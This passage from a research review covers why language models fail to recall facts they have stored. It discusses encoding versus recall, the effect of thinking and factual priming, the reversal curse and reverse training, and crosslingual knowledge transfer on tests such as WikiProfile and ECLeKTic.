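| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts, respectively. With thinking, they failed to recall 11% and 12%. Most of their remaining errors were therefore failures of recall, as were more than 70% of GPT-5.2's.

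Larger Gemma models directly recalled a greater share of the facts they encoded, rising from 6% in the smallest model to 24% in the 4B model, but still only 47% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude, however, that making models larger mainly increases what they encode and does not necessarily improve recall. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of all facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, but the larger models also had many more encoded facts that they could fail to recall.

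### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models do badly on obscure facts, and researchers have usually concluded that the models never stored them. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. The table gives the percentages for Gemini-3-Pro.

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
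| Facts encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6 | 63.3 | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

The gap in recall was about four times the gap in encoding. Some of this difference may come from the test, because a model that encodes nearly every fact has little room for an encoding gap. Page views are also a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. The three smaller Gemma models did not show the same pattern. In the 4B model, for instance, the encoding gap was much larger. Missing knowledge is therefore still a good explanation for many of small models' errors on rare facts.

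Every model except Gemini-2.5-Flash also recalled fewer of its encoded facts when asked in reverse than when asked directly. GPT-5's recall, for example, fell from 82.9% to 74%. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and one common explanation is that training teaches a model the connection in only one direction.

The multiple-choice results are evidence against that explanation. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones when they could see the options, and the other four did about equally well on both. A model that had learned the connection in only one direction should have had trouble recognising the reverse answer, not just producing it.

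However, some of the wrong options in the reverse questions may be easy to rule out. In the Love and Money example, one wrong option is Friends Again, which is identified in the question as the musicians' former group. None of the options for the direct question can be ruled out this way. If many reverse questions have this flaw, the multiple-choice results overstate how well models recognise reverse answers.

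The direct questions also had an advantage, because they share their answer with the tasks used to decide whether a fact is encoded. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on all facts, encoded or not, and separately for each type of answer, such as people and places. Producing the reverse answer remained harder in both checks.

Fine-tuning can create a similar gap between recognising and recalling facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0% after training on a specialist subject. Its scores on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and MedMCQA held steady or rose slightly. These two tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison is weaker than WikiProfile's, which tests the same fact in both formats.

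### Why thinking helps with single facts

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

With thinking, the models trained to think gave a correct answer at least once in eight attempts on more questions, and they also gave one almost every time on more questions. More varied answers could explain the first gain, because one of them is more likely to be right by chance, but variety alone would not make a model more consistent. Step-by-step prompting also increased the number of questions that the three larger Gemma models answered correctly at least once, but it made them less consistent, so greater variety may explain much of their gain.

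Thinking seems to help mostly by giving a model access to facts it already holds, rather than by letting it infer the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues examined facts that the models trained to think did not know when they answered without thinking. With thinking, these models came to know 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not.

The comparison does not rule out inference, because a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. For some encoded facts, the model may also have already answered three of the four questions correctly, so thinking had to fix only one. Still, inference seems unlikely to explain most of these gains, since the questions require no chain of deductions.

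Gekhman and colleagues studied in more detail what happens during thinking. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with thinking on or off. They asked the models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

For each question, they sampled 100 answers with thinking and 100 without, and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more when k was large. In some cases, including Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. Thinking therefore produced correct answers that the models rarely or never gave without it. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps gained no more than the others, though there were few such questions.

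The researchers then tested whether extra computation alone would improve accuracy. A model performs more calculations with every token it processes, even if the text is meaningless. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. With this filler text, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

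The model may work better in thinking mode because of how its developers trained it. To check, the researchers included the phrase "Let me think" only once. This helped less than repeating it, so the extra length must have contributed. In one example, the model gave the wrong year for the engineer Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year after its own thinking, which contained no useful facts, and after equally long filler, but not after a single "Let me think."

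On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved with up to about 2,048 tokens of filler, then declined with more. Even at the best length, filler helped less than real thinking, so the rest of the gain from thinking had to come from its content.

Much of that content is related facts. Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract them from the thinking, then remove anything that restated the question or linked the answer to it. They gave the remaining list to Gemini-2.5-Flash with its thinking switched off. The list recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and worked considerably better than meaningless text of similar length.

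The researchers call this effect factual priming. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong ruler. It answered correctly when given a list of the first nine kings that it had produced while thinking. The list also narrowed the possible answers, so the model may have used inference as well as recall.

The filter could leave in a fact that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. When a stricter version removed every mention of the answer, the facts helped less but still worked considerably better than filler. The facts came from the model's own thinking, so the method revealed knowledge the model already had.

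The same process can mislead a model that invents related facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

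Zhao and colleagues found little benefit from giving reasoning models still more time. They also saw long thinking lead models to make up details that supported their first guess. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on TriviaQA and found cases where thinking replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### What the passage might give away

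WikiProfile's main claim depends on whether completing a passage shows that a model has stored the missing fact. But a passage of about 100 words contains many clues, and a model with enough related knowledge may be able to guess the missing name. The test's design reduces this risk. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which selected the facts, was instructed to avoid easy completions, such as "South Africa" after a passage says an airline is based in Johannesburg. Further checks removed almost two-thirds of its candidates.

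The smallest model, Gemma3-1B, encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages alone rarely gave a weak model the answer. But a stronger model can guess better from the same clues, and this comparison doesn't measure how much better. Passages about events after a model's training ended would be a cleaner test, because the model could complete them only by guessing or inference.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that completing a passage word for word does not prove that a model saw it in training. This may be less of a concern for an obscure person's name than for standard text. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), many of the passages that a small model could continue word for word were software licences and other boilerplate.

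Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested more directly whether a clue reveals knowledge or makes an answer easier to guess. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first token lowered accuracy.

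Some of these corrections could be guesses. Someone who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might say Paris without knowing it. To test for this, Sok and colleagues took questions for which the correct opening of the answer was not among the model's likely choices. They gave the model that opening and, separately, a wrong opening for the same type of answer, to which the model had assigned about the same probability. If the correct opening helped only by narrowing the possibilities, the model should have continued both with equal confidence.

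Four models continued the correct opening more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They therefore had some knowledge of the answers, but the advantage was modest, and many of the corrected answers may still have been guesses. There is also evidence from Llama-3.1 8B, which reasoned step by step 16 times per question without the first token as a clue. It reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

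### How the definitions widen the gap

The definitions make encoding look more common than knowledge even when every question is equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any given question, with or without the passage, and its results are independent. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time (1 − 0.1² = 0.99), but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The definitions alone would create a 33-point gap, about as large as the one Calderon and colleagues found for GPT-5.

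In practice, a model that can answer one question about a fact can often answer the others, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts under the full standard, but 17% when only the two direct questions counted. The 17% figure is a better estimate of how often it would miss an encoded fact that a user asked about in the usual direction.

In 104 comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording and questions in everyday language. Raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99 did not change the main conclusions. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures became more prominent.

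Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions and graded the responses, which might have favoured Google's models. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with its grades on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses, but this check did not cover the choice of facts.

### Facts outside Wikipedia

Models are unusually likely to encode facts from Wikipedia, because developers are likely to include it in training data and many other websites repeat its contents. Calderon and colleagues also took their facts from the opening sections of articles, which tend to cover what is best known about a subject. The finding that strong models encode 95% to 98% of these facts may therefore not apply to company records, local history or specialist research.

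Other work suggests that failure to store facts still limits models on rarer material. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall improves with model size and with how often a topic appears. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier study of one model family in which accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The simpler explanation is that the smaller models had not stored these facts, though size could also affect how well models recall facts they have stored.

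WikiProfile also keeps only questions with a single correct answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used 1,094 questions about obscure subjects for which sources give differing accounts. The three strongest models failed to give any documented answer to only 2.2% to 2.7% of the questions, but often left out some accounts. Thinking did not consistently make their answers more complete. A model can therefore pass a test that asks for one answer while recalling only part of what is known about a subject.

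### Headroom in models that already think

The gap on WikiProfile between what a model knows and its default score depends on whether the model thinks by default. Turning thinking on lets Gemini-3-Pro recall another 14.9% of the facts. But Gemini-3-Pro, like GPT-5, thinks by default, so an ordinary test score already includes most of that gain. Better recall could add about 11 points to that score at most. This estimate may be slightly low, because a fact still counts as known if a model answers correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it.

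In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. It scored 45.2% when forced to answer without thinking, 60.1% with its default thinking, and 61.2% when also instructed to think step by step. The same instruction raised GPT-5.2's score from 90.8% to 91.5%. Default thinking therefore improved GPT-OSS-20B's score by about 15 points, but a tester who started from that default would find only about one point of headroom.

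Training can recover more of this knowledge than an extra instruction can. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. They rewarded correct answers to TriviaQA questions, and the model's score on that test rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score on Natural Questions, a separate set based on Google searches, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. The gain on Natural Questions is better evidence of improved recall because the training questions came from TriviaQA.

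In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied factual priming to training. They gave models a few related facts that did not contain the answer, and rewarded them for adding facts of their own that helped another model answer. They then trained the models to answer directly. Qwen3-8B scored 50.9% on TriviaQA without thinking, 60.1% with its ordinary thinking and 62.3% after both stages of training. Ordinary thinking again accounted for most of the improvement.

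Reinforcement learning can also improve recall in models that answer without thinking. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way and removed test questions that asked for a fact in the training set. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers gave 29.5%, so learning the expected style of answer is unlikely to explain the improvement. A majority vote over 32 answers from the original model helped only slightly.

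The same method failed on SimpleQA's harder questions. All three models scored between 3.6% and 5.4% before training, and training changed their scores by less than a percentage point. Yang and colleagues suggest that the method can do little when a model almost never produces a correct answer. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and may never have encoded most of those facts.

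## Facts learned in one direction and asked in the other

Models do worse on reverse questions about Wikipedia facts than on direct ones, although they can often pick the right answer from a list. The cause is hard to determine from Wikipedia facts because outsiders rarely know whether a model's training text stated a fact in one order or both. To control the order, researchers invent facts and train a model on them.

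### Invented people and celebrity parents

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, then paired them at random to create fictional people such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty people always appeared name first and another thirty description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. A third group appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on all 3,600 sentences and asked about the first two groups in new wordings.

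When the question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names. In the opposite order, it got none of the names and 0.1% of the descriptions right. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have been right about 3% of the time.

A model could score zero even if it had weakly learned the fact, because it might make the right name a hundred times more probable than any wrong one and still almost never write it. The researchers therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, using four sizes of GPT-3 and three training runs for each.

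None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one, which is a probability of about 3 in 100,000 for each. The log-probabilities in this experiment therefore showed no hidden knowledge, although each comparison covered only 30 people, so a very small preference for the correct name could have gone unnoticed.

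When the prompt itself stated the fact in one order, GPT-3 models of every size correctly inferred the reverse in 97% to 100% of cases.

A second test used real people and no fine-tuning. GPT-4 correctly named the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, it gave the celebrity at least once for only 33% of the pairs. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. The 33% compares with 100% in the other direction, because the researchers kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 had correctly named the parent.

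Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative. They did not know what GPT-4's training text contained, its privacy training may have made it less likely to discuss individuals, and small changes to the prompt could have raised the score. A shared surname may also have helped GPT-4 guess some of the children. But Llama-1 models without privacy training were also much better at naming parents than children.

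### Why one order does not teach the other

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the formula that a left-to-right model learns to maximise for a text of D tokens:

log p(x₁, …, x_D) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1})

This is one factorization of the text's probability, and any other order of the tokens gives an equally valid one. For a text with only two tokens, A and B, probability theory requires that

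p(A) × p(B | A) = p(B) × p(A | B)

If A always comes first in the training text, training adjusts only the two factors on the left of the equation. The network never has to compute p(A | B) during training, and nothing forces its probabilities to satisfy the equation.

Suppose a model learns about 100 invented directors, each with one film and all equally common in the text. Given Daphne Barrington's name, it assigns her film a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 99 films. Averaged over all the directors, each film then has a probability of 0.01. By Bayes' rule, a consistent model would answer the reverse question with

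p(name | film) = p(film | name) × p(name) / p(film) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.9

A real network computes the answer to the reverse question from the film's title, rather than by applying Bayes' rule to its own predictions. It may give Barrington's name a probability of 0.01, the same as every other director's.

Theoretical work on very small networks predicts the same tie. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a simplified one-layer model on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026). *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a similar network that after such training the correct reverse answer scores exactly the same as every other candidate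 name. The proof relies on strong simplifications, but its result matches what Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

Experiments that change only the training objective also support this explanation. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two GLM models on the facts about the invented people. GLM models can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. With next-token prediction, both models scored 0% on reversed questions. With blank filling, the smaller model scored 88% and the larger 74%.

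### What training in reversed order repaired

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but trained on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. In the version that worked best for names, they reversed the order of the words but kept each name intact. A sentence saying that Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer then begins with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and ends with "Cruise". In another version, they cut the text into random segments and reversed their order.

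In a test with made-up code words, reversing the training text worked reliably only when the words within each name stayed in their original order. The training text contained every pair in one order and half of the pairs in both, and the model was tested on the missing order for the other half. Ordinary training scored 0%. Reversing the text word by word scored 95.8% when names had two words but 2.0% when they had five, while reversing it with names intact scored 100% at every length.

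The researchers also used biographies of 100,000 invented people, which always began with the person's name. When given all six biographical details and asked for the full name, models trained the ordinary way scored 0%, while those trained with reversal that kept names intact scored 99.0%. When given only the birth date, models trained by any of the methods scored about 0%. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together.

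The third experiment fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on invented celebrities. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning text | Name-first facts: same order | Name-first facts: reversed | Description-first facts: same order | Description-first facts: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 80.3 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 4.0 |
| Also reversed, names intact | 79.0 | 89.7 | 99.7 | 6.0 |
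| Also reversed, random segments | 78.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Reverse training during pretraining had a smaller effect on real facts. The researchers pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. Within ten tries, a normally trained model succeeded on 3.9% of questions, and a model trained in both directions with the same amount of computation succeeded on 10.4%. Both did about equally well when asked to name a celebrity's parent. The scores are low because the models were small and had not been fine-tuned to answer questions.

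None of these gains reflects untapped ability in the original models. The reversed text puts the description before the name, so training on it teaches the model to predict the name from the description, which ordinary training does not.

### Predicting the missing name

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry examined what happens inside models that have overcome the problem. They compared two kinds of training. In the first, a masked model predicts the hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. In the second, masked fine-tuning, an ordinary left-to-right model learns to write out a complete sentence from a copy with gaps.

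Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The researchers tested the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one direction. The answer to each reverse question was the first entity in the original fact, which they call the source. They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source. The table gives the percentage of reverse questions answered correctly.

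| Test | Masked model | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last two tests used a different model for each method, so the table does not show which method is better. But both methods failed completely when training never required the model to predict the source. In another experiment, a masked model saw the second entity in every training sentence but never had to predict it, and it scored 0% when asked for that entity, even in the original order.

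The researchers also looked for signs that the models stored a fact and its reverse together. They recorded activations as a model was about to answer a direct question and the matching reverse question, and the two sets were far apart. A linear probe also failed to distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to some other facts. For masked fine-tuning, these other facts included unrelated ones.

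Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the source must be a prediction target, because the distance measurements used only 20 facts and a linear probe would miss a nonlinear connection.

Jeon and colleagues found shared storage in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. They trained one-layer models on sequences in which A always came before B. When asked for A after B, these models scored between 34% and 56%, while left-to-right models scored 0%. The masked diffusion models could do this because one stored weight from B to A serves a gap on either side of B. This finding and the apparently conflicting one from Coda-Forno and colleagues can both be true. Filling either gap means predicting A from B, whereas Coda-Forno and colleagues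 compared predicting A from B with predicting B from A.

Ma and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to answer reversed questions without ever showing it the second name in a fact followed by the first. They fine-tuned it on 100 invented couples, using facts such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and statements that contain no information about who married whom, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on questions such as who Bob's wife is rose from 0% to about 50%. It reached nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long.

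The couples appeared only in the forward facts, so the method did not supply the answers. But the method changed how the model learned those facts, and a model trained on the forward facts alone showed no sign of the reverse link.

### Absent or hard to produce

These experiments suggest that the reverse fact is absent. However, Calderon and colleagues found that models recognise reverse answers they cannot produce, which suggests that the fact is present but hard to recall. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested both ideas by fine-tuning six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then asking them open and four-option questions. The table gives the range of scores in percent. Scores on the open questions measure how much of the right answer's wording appears in the response.

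| Order in training | Open: same order | Open: reversed | Four options: same order | Four options: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 91.5–97.4 | 0.3–3.9 | 65.3–74.7 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2 | 4.9–11.1 | 22.3–31.4 | 24.2–28.2 |

When the models learned facts with the name before the description, they could hardly ever produce the name from the description, but they usually picked it correctly from four options. When the description came first, they could produce the name but did little better than chance at picking it from four options.

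Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start recall from names. When they asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, 82% to 97% of the facts recalled for reversed questions about people learned name first began with a name. Given four names as options, a model can recall facts about each in the direction it learned them and check which description fits. This doesn't work for description-first facts, because the model cannot get from the name to the description.

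Recognising a reverse answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored the reverse link. Lin and colleagues' models recognised most of the names even though no training sentence about those people put the description before the name. The models in Calderon and colleagues' study could also have recognised answers about Wikipedia facts without a stored reverse link. Calderon and colleagues' results still show that the models hold the facts in some form.

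The form of forced choice matters for the same reason. Berglund and colleagues scored each name without showing the model a list, as in cloze scoring, and found no sign that it knew the answer. Lin and colleagues listed the options in the prompt, and their models chose correctly about 70% of the time. The two studies also used different models, but a tester who used only one of these methods could misjudge what a model knows.

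Both readings are partly right, because "the reverse fact" can mean either the information that Barrington directed the film or a direct link from the film to her name. The information is in the weights, and a tester with a list of directors could find her by asking about each one in turn, but the direct link may be missing. In the invented example, answering one reverse question this way would take 100 direct questions.

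### Facts met in one order or in both

Golovneva and colleagues point out that training text from the internet is likely to contain the most common facts in both directions, while many rarer facts appear only once, and so in one direction. A celebrity's parent may rarely be the subject of a text, even though the celebrity often is.

An average score on real facts can therefore make a model seem partly able to reverse facts when it can't do so at all. If a third of the celebrity pairs had appeared in both orders in GPT-4's training data, and it had learned only those in both orders, it would have named 33% of the children without reversing anything. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, but Kitouni and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral 7B. After they fine-tuned it on Wikipedia passages, it correctly answered 21% of direct questions and 5.2% of reverse ones. Its reverse score had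 been about the same when fine-tuning began, so those few facts had probably appeared in the other order in its pretraining data.

The stage of training seems to matter less than the order in which a fact is stated. Golovneva and colleagues included the biographies in pretraining, and models trained the ordinary way still scored 0% on full names. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical when models trained on facts in both orders.

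Invented and real facts also differ in other ways that could affect the results. A well-known fact may appear in thousands of documents alongside related facts, which gives a model other ways to reach the answer, while a fine-tuned fact appears in only a few dozen similar sentences. The failures with invented people therefore show what one-directional training does, but not how often real facts are affected.

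### Which failures count as hidden knowledge

The answer to a reversed question counts as hidden knowledge if the model can produce it with unchanged weights and without the tester supplying candidate answers. Models recall some Wikipedia facts in reverse only when they think before answering, and these facts meet this standard as long as the answers are hard to guess. The model may find such an answer by proposing names and checking each against a fact in the direction it learned, but the names and facts still come from its own weights.

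GPT-3 answered direct questions about the invented people correctly, but neither its answers nor its probabilities showed any trace of the reversed facts, so this is not a case of a model knowing far more than its scores showed. If a model can only pick the name from a list, the tester should credit it with knowing the direct fact, not with reverse recall.

A tester who gets a wrong answer to a reverse question should also ask the direct question. If the model answers that correctly, it has stored the fact, and the tester can let it reason before answering or sample several answers to see whether it can also answer the reverse question. If it also gets the direct question wrong, the error may have nothing to do with direction.

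## Facts and refusals that depend on the language of the question

The actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in the German versions of his films. A language model may name Meister when asked in German but fail when asked the same question in Korean, so its default score depends partly on the language of the test.

Several things could cause this. The model may misread the question because its Korean is weak, or it may understand the question but not recognise a name in Korean script. It may have stored the fact in a form it can retrieve only from German text. Or the right answer may be its most likely answer in both languages, but less likely in Korean, so that more of its sampled answers are wrong. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer would help only in this last case.

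### Facts with a Wikipedia article in only one language

*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from facts that probably appear mainly in one language in models' training data. The researchers sampled 100 articles from each of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, as of July 2023, using only articles with no equivalent in the other 11 editions. Each article had at least 200 characters and at least 100 views that year.

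Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators discarded general-knowledge questions and added details that foreign readers would need, such as changing "Survivor" to the Israeli adaptation of "Survivor". After machine translation and a second round of human checks, the test had 384 questions, each in 12 languages.

The main score, overall success, counts a question as correct in a given language only if the model also answers it correctly in the source language, which is the language of the article. The transfer score leaves out facts that the model misses in the source language:

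transfer score = correct in both languages / correct in the source language

The table gives the results in percent. The first column of figures follows from the other two.

| Model | Correct in source language | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64.0 | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.5 | 34.6 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
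| Gemma 2 9B | 21.6 | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.3 | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9.3 | 1.6 | 17.2 |

In 22% of all cases, Gemini 2.0 Pro gave the right answer in the source language but not in the language of the test. The small models missed most of the facts even in the source language, so their low overall scores are weak evidence of how well they transfer knowledge between languages.

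The test assumes that a missing Wikipedia article means a model's training data contains little about the subject in that language. If Korean websites also discuss Meister, a model could answer in Korean without transferring anything from German, and its score would be too high. The results do not seem to depend on how obscure the articles are. On a second set of 964 questions from widely read articles, Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 67.8%.

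### Scores since 2025

Google Research's April 2025 blog post *ECLeKTic* reports 52.6% overall success for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 points more than its predecessor. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer and older models. Gemini 3 Flash answered 60.5% of questions correctly in languages other than the source, 8.0 points less than in the source languages. This measure is more lenient than overall success because it doesn't also require a correct answer in the source language.

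Progress looks slow by the more lenient measure. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.9% in the target languages, 8.8 points below its source-language score. The two studies used different judge models, so small differences between their figures mean little.

Bajpai and colleagues also point out that the transfer score can be low even when a model has no language gap. If a model answers every question correctly on 60% of attempts in every language, its transfer score is only 60%, because a correct answer in the source language does not make a correct answer in another language any more likely.

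One proposed method is to ask each question ten times in every language and plot the success rate in the target languages against the rate in the source language. The score is the slope of a line fitted through the origin. A score of 82% means that if the model always answers a question correctly in the source language, it answers it correctly about 82% of the time in the target languages.

Two open OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, both had a slope of about 82%, although the larger model had higher target-language accuracy (25.4% against 18.0%) and a higher transfer score (61% against 53.5%). The larger model knew more in the source languages but was no better at using that knowledge in other languages. Goldman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5, where a more than fivefold increase in size beyond 14 billion parameters added only about 7 points to the transfer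 score. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from size, in a test covering five languages.

### Hints, names and scripts

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful hints to find out why it failed. The table gives the results in percent.

| Added to the question | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| Suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 |
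| Name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Source language and title of the article | 47.4 | 75.8 |
| Passage from the article, in the source language | 94.3 | 96.0 |

The passage contains the answer, so the last row measures comprehension. Gemini's score of 94.3% shows that it understood the questions and could answer in the target languages, so weak command of the language explains few of its failures.

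Naming the source language raised overall success by about 7 points. Because the language reveals very little about the answer, most of that gain probably came from knowledge already in the weights. Adding the title raised success further, but that gain is harder to interpret because a title can give the answer away. For instance, the Brad Pitt question comes from the article on Tobias Meister, whose name is the answer.

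Transfer also depends heavily on script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian, unrelated languages that both use the Latin alphabet, but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Scores also varied with direction, averaging 78.6% for facts from Hindi articles asked in other languages and 59.6% for facts from articles in other languages asked in Hindi.

The effect of script seems specific to factual recall. Across the models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, the average slope on ECLeKTic was 79.1% between languages that share a script and 61.7% between languages that do not. On school mathematics, the figures were almost equal, at 89.6% and 89.1%. If the gap came from trouble reading other scripts, it should have appeared in mathematics too.

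Names are a likely cause of the gap between languages, because factual questions can require the model to connect a foreign spelling with a particular person or place, while mathematics problems do not. Piratla and colleagues tested this by restoring the original spelling of names in translated questions and leaving the rest unchanged. This closed 60% to 70% of the gap in Gemini 2.0 models, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

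The original spelling also indicates the source language, which helps even without a name, so name matching may not explain the whole recovery. Models also don't always need to have seen a name in the script of the question. Piratla and colleagues found the place name Pavagadh on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, but a question about it was answered correctly in almost every language.

### Barriers in a mixed-language exam

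In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) used the MMLU exam to test 15 models for knowledge barriers between languages. They translated each question and its four options into languages chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, because a model could do well on a fully translated exam if it had learned the same subject separately in, say, French and English.

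GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.82% on the English exam to 68.61% on the mixed one, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 60.54% to 48.62%. Yet the models in the translation test translated into English nearly as well as Google Translate.

Some of the loss came from a bias against options in a different language. The models did worst when the correct option was the only one in another language. When a wrong option was the only one in another language, they scored higher than on the English exam, apparently because they avoided that option. The drop on the mixed exam therefore overstates how much knowledge the models fail to use.

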